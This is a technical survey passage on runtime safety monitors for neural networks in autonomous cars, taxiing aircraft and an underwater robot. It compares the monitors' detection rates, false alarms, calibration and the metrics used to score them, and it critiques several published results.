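In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) extended the prediction of danger from a single steering network to a complete driving system. They ran Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA simulator and recorded the outputs of four modules 20 times a second: detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. The monitor model combines five successive sets of these outputs and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds. Unlike SelfOracle, it learns from examples of collisions. It has only about 25,000 parameters and runs in 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

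The tests covered a highway on which other cars cut in and an intersection with crossing traffic. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold on separate data so that the monitor would flag about 5% of safe frames. In the last three seconds before a collision, it flagged 49% of frames on the highway and 65% at the intersection. An auto-encoder that read the same module outputs flagged 11% and 23%. This auto-encoder was inspired by SelfOracle, which reads camera images instead, so the comparison does not show how well SelfOracle would have done.

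The monitor raised at least one alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 intersection collisions, with median lead times of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds, respectively. But its per-drive precision on the highway was 37%, because it also raised an alarm on 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely. A monitor that raised an alarm on every drive would have had a precision of 33%. Highway drives averaged about 430 frames, so even a low false alarm rate per frame gives most drives at least one false alarm. Requiring three consecutive alarms only reduced the number of safe drives with false alarms from 42 to 39.

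The highway lead time, a median of 4.2 seconds, is also less impressive than it seems. The monitor was trained to predict collisions within three seconds, so at least half of the first alarms came in frames labelled safe in the test. Some of these alarms may have been early recognition of danger, and others may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision.

What distinguishes EvoEye is how it collects more training data. After the first round of training, it spends another six hours simulating drives chosen to expose the monitor's mistakes. For each drive, it calculates the average difference between the predicted risk *ŷ* and the correct label *y*, which is 1 in the three seconds before a collision and 0 otherwise:

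*f* = (1/*n*) Σ|*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*|.

The program picks an earlier drive at random and checks the errors on drives with similar settings, such as the speeds and starting positions of the other cars. If those errors are large or vary widely, it will probably simulate another drive with similar settings. Otherwise it is more likely to pick new settings at random. The probability of choosing similar settings is the mean of those errors plus their standard deviation, divided by the largest such sum for any drive so far. After every 20 new drives, the program retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

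With the 5% setting, the search raised the share of dangerous frames detected from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. Six more hours of randomly chosen drives gave 43% and 70%, so the random data made detection worse on the highway. Cheng and colleagues also report that the search recovered 31% of the dangerous frames that the first version had missed on the highway and 48% of those it had missed at the intersection, compared with 14% and 39% for random drives.

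The search can find blind spots only by changing its settings (20 on the highway and 10 at the intersection), which control the movements of other vehicles. It would never test the network in heavy smoke, on a flooded road or with a person lying under the car, however many hours it simulated.

### From the simulator to a physical track

Only Ayerdi and colleagues also tested their monitors on a physical vehicle, a rover that follows coloured tape on a laboratory floor at 0.4 metres a second. They caused failures by applying filters to the camera images, by changing the surroundings (for instance, covering a line or adding an obstacle) and by using faulty networks. They also recorded runs with milder versions of these disturbances, in which the rover completed its lap. The table shows the share of runs with an alarm for each of the two circuits.

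| Disturbance | Result | Mirror check | SelfOracle (variational) | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | Left the track | 35%, 65% | 9%, 10% | 31%, 37% |
| Changed surroundings | Left the track | 44%, 56% | 10%, 10% | 11%, 11% |
| Faulty network | Left the track | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 53%, 33% |
| Image filter | Completed the lap | 50%, 8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Changed surroundings | Completed the lap | 22%, 44% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
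| Faulty network | Completed the lap | 53%, 23% | 0%, 0% | 43%, 13% |

The version of SelfOracle that caught every bad-weather failure in the simulator caught about a tenth of the comparable failures on the rover. Timing may explain part of the drop, because the bad weather in the simulator lasted for the whole drive, while the rover usually left the track five to seven seconds after the filter came on. In the simulator, the auto-encoder was also trained and tested on the same track. The rover's auto-encoder was trained on other circuits, so even a normal lap of the test circuit may have produced large reconstruction errors and raised the threshold. A car on public roads is like the rover in this respect, because it constantly passes scenery that its training images did not contain.

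The lower half of the table shows the results for unusual images that the network handles well. On the first circuit, the mirror check raised an alarm on 35% of the filtered runs that ended in failure and on 50% of those that did not, so a designer couldn't use its alarms to decide when to stop the rover. SelfOracle raised no alarms on the completed runs, but it also raised few on the failed ones.

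A designer could lower SelfOracle's threshold or raise the one for the mirror check, but would need representative failures to know by how much. Conformal methods for setting thresholds, discussed later with robot arms, don't assume a gamma distribution, but they still require calibration data that resemble future drives, so data from sunny laps would not be suitable for setting a threshold for fog.

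The ranking also depends on the available computing power. On Grewal and colleagues' desktop computer, an ensemble of ten took less than 5 milliseconds per image. On the rover, an ensemble of the same size took slightly more than the 100 milliseconds available between images. Monte Carlo dropout with 16 runs took 175 milliseconds there, and SelfOracle's simplest auto-encoder took 11.

The published tests of SelfOracle, the ensembles, MarMot and EvoEye all scored the monitors on recorded drives, so no alarm slowed a car. Whether an alarm makes the whole vehicle safer depends on what the fallback does. The designers of a speed-sign monitor scored theirs by this effect on vehicle safety. Braking four seconds before the car leaves a foggy track would probably prevent the failure, but braking 55 times an hour on a sunny road with traffic behind could cause other failures.

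## A monitor for a speed-sign classifier, and how to score it

An autonomous car usually reads speed-limit signs with a classifier that picks one sign from a fixed list. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a monitor for the classifier is easier to evaluate than one for a steering network. The monitor that takes the least computation needs no extra network and raises an alarm whenever the classifier's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold.

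### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one number *z* for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that add up to one:

score of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The highest score is the classifier's confidence. If the logits for the 30, 80 and 50 km/h signs are 5, 2 and 1, the classifier chooses 30 km/h with a confidence of 93.6%. Logits of −5, −8 and −9 would give the same confidence, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high score therefore means that one sign fits the image much better than the others, but not necessarily that it fits well. The exponential function also magnifies differences, so doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 99.7%.

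In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on the real digits it misread. Confidence was still useful for ranking the classifier's answers, because it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The area under the ROC curve was 97% for the digits, 93% for a set of photographs with 10 classes and 87% for one with 100 classes.

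A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the mismatch by sorting *n* answers into groups *B* of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) · |accuracy of *B* − average confidence of *B*|.

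On the photographs with 100 classes, this error was 4.9% for a small network of an older design and 16.5% for a modern one with 110 layers. A plausible reason, given by Guo and colleagues, is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still improve its score by making the network more confident.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number *T*, which engineers choose using labelled images kept out of training. With *T* = 2, the confidence in the example falls from 93.6% to 73.6%, but the chosen sign stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the large network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

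Better calibration helps a monitor less than we might expect from these figures. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the confidence values but not their order, so a monitor whose threshold is adjusted to match would raise exactly the same alarms as before. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on about 100 of every 10,000 answers it gives with 99% confidence. Temperature scaling also assumes that the images on the road resemble those used to choose *T*. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated when the data changed, as road images would in fog.

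### Learning from degraded signs

Researchers at the universities of York and Oxford trained a monitor model to recognise the conditions in which a sign classifier does badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a process that amounts to six steps:

1. Identify what could degrade the images. They chose haze, from fog or spray, and blur, from rain or grease on the lens.
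2. Apply each effect at five strengths, including zero, in all 25 combinations. They started with 4,110 German images of seven speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h, which gave 102,750 images.
3. Run the classifier on each of the 25 sets and record its accuracy.
4. Label every image in a set with the vehicle's proper response to that level of accuracy.
5. Train a second network to predict the label from the image alone.
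6. Run this network in parallel with the classifier on the same camera images.

The haze effect mixes each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C* at a strength ε between 0 and 1:

*x′* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*.

Haze at ε = 0.5 halves the contrast between a black digit and its white background. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. After inspecting the results, the researchers limited the strength to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to avoid unrealistic images.

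| Classifier's accuracy on the set | Vehicle's response | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of the test images. A monitor that always chose "drive normally" would have scored 60%, since 15 of the 25 sets have that label.

The 92% is probably optimistic. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before setting a fifth of them aside for testing, so for nearly every test image, the training data contained other versions of the same photograph. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, worked with a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They avoided this problem by putting all pictures of any given runway in either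 the training data or the validation data, because a random split would have put near-copies in both.

Each label also applies to a whole set of images rather than a single image. On undegraded signs the classifier is 98% accurate, so it misreads about 82 of the 4,110. All 82 are labelled "drive normally", so even a perfect monitor of this kind would let them pass. In a set with 70% accuracy, it would let nearly a third of the signs pass misread. The monitor estimates how accurate the classifier is in the current haze and blur, which is more useful for choosing a speed in fog than for deciding whether to trust the reading of one sign.

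### Degradations missing from the training data

Vardal and colleagues tested the monitor only on haze and blur, at the same strengths as in training, and not on snow covering part of a sign, a low sun or a branch in front of the digits. They also spread each effect evenly over the image, whereas a raindrop on the lens blurs only one patch. They plan to study uneven effects. The monitor is a classifier, so it would assign one of its three labels to a snow-covered sign, and nothing in its training makes the cautious label more likely.

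A fairer test would leave some degradations out of development. *RAT* (2025) tests another kind of error detector this way, one that estimates how much an image must change before the classifier changes its answer. The researchers used only clean images for validation, then tested the detector on 15 types of corruption. It did better than the existing methods on all 15, but that does not establish that it is good enough for a car.

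*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) compares 16 monitors on images that were ambiguous, corrupted, invalid or deliberately altered to fool the classifier. For each type, some monitors did particularly well, but covering all four types required several monitors.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor model can be designed to detect unusual inputs or wrong outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues, as Ferreira and colleagues do, that monitors should be scored on how well they detect wrong outputs. It points out that even a perfect detector of unusual images would make two kinds of mistake.

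| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | No alarm, correctly | Missed error |
| Unusual image | False alarm | Alarm, correctly |

They also object that "unusual" has no clear boundary. In one example, a classifier was right on 93.7% of a set of photographs. Brightening the images in three steps reduced this to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any choice of which step made the images out-of-distribution would be arbitrary. It is usually much clearer whether an answer is wrong, and anyone with labelled images can check.

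To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unusual ones and tested two networks on each pair, giving 54 scenarios. The unusual images showed unknown kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unusual images. When the unusual images showed unknown objects, which the classifier always gets wrong, this detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. It missed more with the altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many correct answers.

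The 7% depends on how many of the test images are unusual. Suppose a classifier is 93.7% accurate on familiar images and sees familiar and unknown objects in equal numbers. A perfect detector of unknown objects would catch 94% of the classifier's errors. If only one image in 100 showed an unknown object, as might happen on an ordinary road, the same detector would catch 14%, because most errors would come from familiar images.

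The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, checks whether the classifier's activations stay within the ranges they occupied in training. It caught the most errors but did not stand out at finding unusual images. Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of it by leaving out misclassified training images, which in one case were only 127 of 50,000. This raised its average detection rate from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

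Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also criticise this family of methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor the distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training images measures whether the image is out-of-distribution. For example, a familiar image can be ambiguous and make the classifier uncertain. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem. Such a detector may therefore be unreliable even for finding unusual inputs.

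The main objection to training a monitor on errors, as the York and Oxford method does, is that the monitor may not recognise kinds of error missing from its examples. The undegraded signs supplied only about 82 errors, too few to train a network well. The ten sets with an accuracy below 70% contain more than 16,000 errors, but haze and blur caused nearly all of them. A detector of unusual inputs needs no examples of errors, so it has some chance of flagging other conditions, such as snow. Retraining the classifier also changes which signs it misreads, so engineers will then have to label the images again and retrain the monitor.

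The objection is weaker against Guérin and colleagues' argument, which is about scoring. They fitted their monitors to ordinary training images, without examples of unsafe inputs, and used the errors only to evaluate the monitors. A designer can do the same with any monitor, as long as the test includes errors from conditions that were absent in training.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

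To allow for errors that differ in severity, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that depend on the consequences for the whole system. The designer first defines two numbers for what follows each output: a safety return *S*, which is lower if the result is more dangerous, and a mission return *M*, which is lower if the system does less of its job. Averaged over a representative test set, the measures are:

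safety gain = *S*(model with monitor) − *S*(model alone),

residual hazard = *S*(perfect model) − *S*(model with monitor),

availability cost = *M*(model alone) − *M*(model with monitor).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, each missed error reduces safety by one unit and each false alarm reduces mission performance by one unit. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then the safety gain is *pd*, the residual hazard is *p*(1 − *d*) and the availability cost is (1 − *p*)*f*.

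Weighting errors by their consequences can reverse a ranking of monitors. Suppose a classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 signs. Twenty of the errors are dangerous, such as reading 30 km/h as 80, and have a hazard of 1 each. The other 80 are minor, such as reading 80 as 70, and have a hazard of 0.05 each. An alarm on an error removes its hazard, and a false alarm reduces the mission's value by one unit.

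| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors caught | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Minor errors caught | 78 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Detection rate | 86% | 60% |
| False alarms | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Safety gain | 0.0119 | 0.0201 |
| Residual hazard | 0.0121 | 0.0039 |
| Availability cost | 0.090 | 0.045 |

Monitor A has the better detection rate but is worse on all three measures. The gap widens if the fallback adds risk, as when sudden slowing causes a rear-end collision. If every alarm adds a hazard of 0.1, the safety gain falls to 0.0096 for monitor B and to −0.0057 for monitor A, so the car would be safer with no monitor than with monitor A.

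### Three tests of the measures

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on three tasks. The first used a photograph classifier on images with altered brightness. A monitor that used the classifier's internal features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. By the formulas above, it raised an alarm on 23% of the wrong outputs and 23% of the right ones, so it was no better than chance. A monitor based on an auto-encoder caught 57% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 45%.

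In the second, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. It looked good when scored on the detector's errors, with a detection rate of about 76% and a false alarm rate of about 9%, but much worse when scored on accidents. Without the monitor, the car would have hit the pedestrian in 15% of the 53 drives. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced the car's running time by 80 percentage points. A single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive, so if false alarms occurred independently in 9% of frames, half of all drives would end within eight frames.

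The third task was emergency landing for a drone that has lost its position. A network proposes landing areas and the monitor rejects those that appear to include a road or building. If it rejects all of them, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how well it rejected unsafe areas, but about a third when judged by where the drone would land, because rejecting a good area sometimes left no better option.

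Vardal and colleagues tied their monitor's labels to fallbacks but did not calculate such measures. Their accuracy of 92% gives equal weight to two mistakes, driving normally when the car should stop and slowing down unnecessarily. The new measures would separate the two, but the designer would still have to decide how much availability to give up for a given gain in safety.

### A fuzzy monitor for automated driving

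*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) applies the three measures to a monitor whose rules people can read. The monitor uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and simple image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur to predict whether a camera-based detector will miss an object.

The monitor groups similar conditions into clouds, each with a typical example called a prototype. Membership is "fuzzy", meaning that it is a matter of degree:

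membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²),

where the distance is from the prototype and σ describes the spread of the cloud. At a distance of σ, the membership is 0.5. Each cloud has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable in those conditions.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a collection of real driving scenes, using a published object detector. The monitor formed ten clouds, and its rules rated the detector as unreliable in two. One of these covered clear nights on city streets with very low brightness and contrast. The researchers excluded both clouds from the conditions in which the car may use the detector. They tested the monitor on the 87% of 2,626 further images that met the remaining conditions, and compared it with random guessing and three common types of classifier.

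| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest availability cost but also the lowest safety gain. It raised an alarm on about 4% of the images with a missed object and 2.5% of the others. In the abstract, Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim a better increase in safety than other monitors achieved. They attribute the low gain to the exclusions, which they say left little for a monitor to improve. But the detector still missed an object in about 40% of the images, so there was plenty of room for a gain.

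The comparison is also rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals in the table range from 0.40 to 0.47. The monitors may have been scored on different images.

In a second test, the only error counted was missing a stopped car ahead, which happened in about 0.5% of the images, or roughly 11 cases. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them and had an availability cost of 0.032. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain and no availability cost. The neural network caught about 85% of these errors but raised a false alarm on 77% of the other images. Both detection rates are imprecise because there were so few cases.

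The fuzzy rules may be more useful before a drive than during it. An engineer can read in a rule that the detector is unreliable on dark city streets, check this against the images in that cloud, and keep the car from using the detector on such streets. A network trained on degraded signs has no such rules to read, although its designers know which degradations they added.

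## Combining monitors on a taxiing aircraft and an underwater robot

An aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway also carries a satellite-navigation receiver, inertial sensors and a clock. Engineers can use these to check the neural network that processes the camera images, but they then have to combine the results of many checks into one decision. NASA researchers studied this problem on Autonomous Centerline Tracking (ACT), a system that taxis an uninhabited aircraft down the middle of a runway.

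ACT's camera is on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). Positive values indicate right for both errors. A simple controller converts these estimates into steering commands.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes monitoring in two parts. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) uses simulations before deployment to find the conditions in which the network is unreliable. R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) runs on the aircraft and checks rules, many with limits that come from SYSAI's results.

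### From an offline boundary to a runtime check

SYSAI repeats four steps:

1. Choose a set of conditions, such as the starting position, the heading and the time of day.
2. Simulate a taxi run and record the largest cross-track error.
3. Update a statistical model that predicts this error for untried conditions.
4. Use the model to choose the most informative conditions for the next run, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe ones.

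Choosing the runs carefully saves a lot of time, because each takes about three minutes. Trying every combination of 20 positions and 20 headings would take 20 hours. Adding ten times of day would increase that to 200 hours, and also adding 100 possible positions for a speck of dirt on the lens would increase it to more than two years.

The results depend heavily on the definition of a safe run. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) varied the starting position and heading. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 metres) of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) and all stayed within 50 feet (15 metres). The researchers used 40 feet for their later analyses. This limit is lenient compared with Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, a similar system, which was to stay within 1.5 metres, according to *Formal Analysis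 and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

With the limit fixed, SYSAI's model gives a boundary around the combinations of starting position and heading that lead to safe runs. R2U2 needs a test that it can calculate quickly, so the engineers approximate the boundary with a simple shape such as an ellipse:

(*c*₀/*a*)² + (*h*₀/*b*)² ≤ 1,

where *c*₀ and *h*₀ are the cross-track and heading errors at the start, and *a* and *b* come from the boundary. Suppose *a* is 6 metres and *b* is 12 degrees. A start at 3 metres and 6 degrees gives 0.5 and passes. A start at 5 metres and 8 degrees gives 1.14 and fails, although it would have passed two separate limits of 6 metres and 12 degrees. The real region would not be centred on zero, because runs that started left of the centreline succeeded more often than those that started on the right.

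R2U2 takes the starting position from the navigation system, so an error by the network cannot make an unsafe start look safe.

### A rule about the last ten seconds

Other rules concern how the run develops over time. The engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when something is true. One rule is that an aircraft already near the right edge of the runway must not keep pointing further right for ten seconds. In temporal logic, this is

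¬H[10 s](*cte* > θ ∧ *he* > 0),

where *cte* is the cross-track error, *he* is the heading error and θ is the distance from the centreline at which the rule applies. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and H[10 s] means "at every moment of the last ten seconds". A mirror-image rule covers the left edge.

Waiting ten seconds prevents false alarms from brief errors, which the controller would correct anyway, but the aircraft keeps drifting during that time. Another rule keeps its speed below 5 metres a second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees to the right moves 4.4 metres sideways in ten seconds, and one pointing 10 degrees to the right moves 8.7 metres. The designer has to set θ far enough from the runway's edge to allow for this drift and for the fallback.

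This rule can miss an intermittent problem, as can a fault counter that resets after one success. For example, it can miss a drift to the right if a noisy heading estimate falls below zero every nine seconds. R2U2 can also limit the number of bad outputs per minute, which would catch this pattern.

A more serious weakness is that *cte* and *he* are the network's own estimates. If the aircraft is 11 metres right of the centreline but the network estimates 2 metres, the estimate still satisfies the rule. Other rules check that the estimates do not freeze or jump, but a wrong estimate that changes smoothly satisfies those too. He and Schumann added signals from the navigation system, such as the aircraft's speed down the runway, but they do not treat its measurements as verified.

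### Daylight, dirt and a second network

In the experiments, the network's success rate varied with the time of day in ways its designers could not easily have guessed. Its training images simulated conditions at 9 a.m. Earlier in the morning, the images were darker and the success rate was lower. The rate also dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway in view of the camera. The resulting rule allows ACT to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which includes the first half hour of this decline.

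A clock check needs almost no computation and works no matter how badly the network misreads the image. But the time of day is only a proxy for the lighting. The shadow would appear at a different hour in another season or on a runway with a different orientation, so a rule based on the sun's position would be easier to transfer.

The researchers also simulated dirt on the lens by placing a black square at different points in the image. The square had little effect in most places, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the aircraft fail to follow the centreline. The monitor therefore takes the dirt's position into account, since reacting to any spot of a certain size would raise many false alarms. A conventional algorithm finds the blocked parts of the image, and the monitor adds up their weights from SYSAI's map of sensitive areas. Suppose a blocked cell near the horizon has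 a weight of 0.8 and one in the sky 0.02. Two blocked cells near the horizon then score 1.6, while ten in the sky score 0.2. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, R2U2 treats the dirt as a hazard.

The fallback for dirt may be another neural network. He and Schumann had two networks for the same task. The first performed better overall but was more sensitive to dirt and failed when it covered certain critical spots. R2U2 switches to the second network when dirt covers one of those spots. Other rules choose a network by position, because the first was more accurate well to the right of the centreline and the second was more accurate to the left. The dirt and position rules can conflict if dirt appears while the aircraft is far to the right, and He and Schumann do not specify which takes precedence. Another rule limits how often R2U2 may switch, so that the aircraft does not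 keep alternating between components.

If neither network is suitable, R2U2 switches to a conventional fallback. He and colleagues list dead reckoning, stopping and contacting a remote operator as fallbacks. Dead reckoning calculates the aircraft's position from its last known position and its speed and direction since then. At 5 metres a second, a 1-degree error in direction puts the calculated position 1.5 metres off to the side after 17 seconds, so dead reckoning can cover a short gap but not a three-minute taxi run.

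The design is based on ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Like the Simplex architecture (covered in a later section), it treats the complex component as untrusted and relies on a simpler monitor and fallback.

### Merging the verdicts

He and colleagues combine the monitors' results using Boolean conditions, mainly "and" and "or". The choice between the two has a large effect on the combined detection and false alarm rates. Suppose two monitors each have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and their errors are independent.

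| Condition for the fallback | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either monitor raises an alarm | 96% | 3.96% |
| Both monitors raise an alarm | 64% | 0.04% |

Combining monitors with "or" suits those that look for different hazards, such as dirt and excessive speed, because no single problem would trigger both. But each new rule adds false alarms. He and Schumann list 28 rules. If each raised a false alarm independently on one taxi run in 1,000, and any alarm triggered a fallback, about one run in 36 would be interrupted without cause. Their rules tolerate short violations to limit these false alarms.

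Neither paper gives a detection rate or false alarm rate for the monitors. The experiments measured where the networks fail, which helps set the limits, but did not measure how well the 28 rules work together.

### Choosing the most reliable position estimate

A team at the aerospace company Collins used monitors with Boeing's taxiing system under the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Most of these monitors estimate the aircraft's position independently, rather than looking for signs that the network might be wrong. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four monitors.

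| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity | Preferred source of position |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by its edges and pattern | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration | If the other two are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | Allows recovery after slowing or stopping |

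The order reflects how quickly the errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the sideways velocity produces a position error of 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration produces a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds but 4.5 metres after 30, because the software integrates acceleration twice to get position.

A selector continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. Another program, the contingency manager, uses this estimate to choose between normal speed, slow speed and a halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, which is proportional to the square of the speed. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, an aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second but only 3.1 metres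 from half that speed. Slowing down also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The tests of sign classifiers and steering networks showed that many unusual images are harmless, so a monitor that flags them can raise false alarms. In Cofer's design, the confidence monitor only helps determine when the aircraft may resume, so a false alarm prolongs an existing interruption. If the monitor could stop the aircraft, each false alarm would block the runway.

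Selecting one monitor fails if that monitor is wrong but reports high confidence. If the computer-vision monitor follows a seam in the concrete instead of the painted line, it may report a small error and override a GPS estimate that is nearly right. Taking the middle of three estimates would protect against one such mistake, but two drifting estimates could outvote a good one.

The Collins team generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that the software meets them. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the merging logic, but it does not show that the sensors' estimates of their own accuracy are right.

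The team tested the monitors with networks it had deliberately trained poorly. One had learned only from morning images and had to taxi at 4 p.m., and another had learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations that gave no detection or false alarm rates, and a badly trained network is easier to catch than a good one that occasionally errs. Cofer also cautions that the approach is worthwhile only if the monitors and the fallback are easier to verify than the network.

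*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to estimate the missing rates for a simpler monitor, which stops the aircraft after a set number of consecutive failed checks. The method replaces TaxiNet with a table of how often it mistakes one position for another. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off and the probability that the monitor aborts the run. A designer can compare these probabilities for different settings of the number of failed checks. Because the table gives only average error rates, the calculation will be too optimistic if a shadow causes the same error in one image after another.

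### Separating thruster health from trust in the diagnosis

On the aircraft, the monitors check a network that processes data about the outside world. On an underwater robot at Vanderbilt University, a network monitors the robot's hardware, and a second monitor checks that network. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of this arrangement on a simulated BlueROV2, a small vehicle with four horizontal and two vertical thrusters.

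The diagnostic network takes 13 inputs: the command to each thruster, the speed of each thruster and the commanded change of heading. It outputs one of 22 diagnoses. One means that all thrusters are healthy, one covers the vertical thrusters, and the other 20 identify a horizontal thruster and its remaining efficiency. If the efficiency is between 50% and 90%, the robot reduces the matching thruster on the other side to the same level. If it is below 50%, the robot switches both off. A wrong diagnosis could therefore weaken a healthy thruster.

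To judge whether to trust a diagnosis, the monitor uses a further neural network that turns each input into a point. Its training places inputs with the same diagnosis close together. The monitor then calculates how poorly an input *x* fits a diagnosis *y*:

α(*x*, *y*) = distance to the centre of *y* / distance to the nearest other centre.

If the distances are 2 and 4, α is 0.5. The monitor compares this value with those of labelled examples kept out of training, a method called conformal prediction. The *credibility* of the diagnosis is the share of these examples that fit their own diagnosis no better. The *confidence* is 1 minus the highest such share for any other diagnosis. Stojcsics and colleagues searched for the weighting of the two that best separated right from wrong diagnoses in eight test sequences. They arrived at

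score = 0.9 · credibility − 0.3 · confidence,

and the robot accepts a diagnosis if the score exceeds −0.1. The minus sign has an odd effect, as three invented cases show.

| Case | Credibility | Confidence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen diagnosis fits | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.24 | Accepted |
| No diagnosis fits | 0.05 | 0.97 | −0.25 | Rejected |
| A different diagnosis fits much better | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.05 | Accepted |

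The monitor should reject the third case. Such cases may have been rare in the tests, because the two networks have nearly the same design and the same training data, so they probably agree most of the time. For the same reason, they may also make the same mistakes.

The diagnostic network was right 93% of the time on validation data from the same simulated missions as its training data, but only 84% of the time on new missions with sharper turns. The published figures for the new missions imply the following rates.

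| Monitor | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 70% | 1.6% |
| Diagnostic network's own confidence, threshold 99% | 95% | 79% |

With the combined score, about 5% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with 16% without a monitor. The paper's results for credibility alone are inconsistent because they imply that the robot accepted more correct diagnoses than it accepted in total.

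### One decision structure

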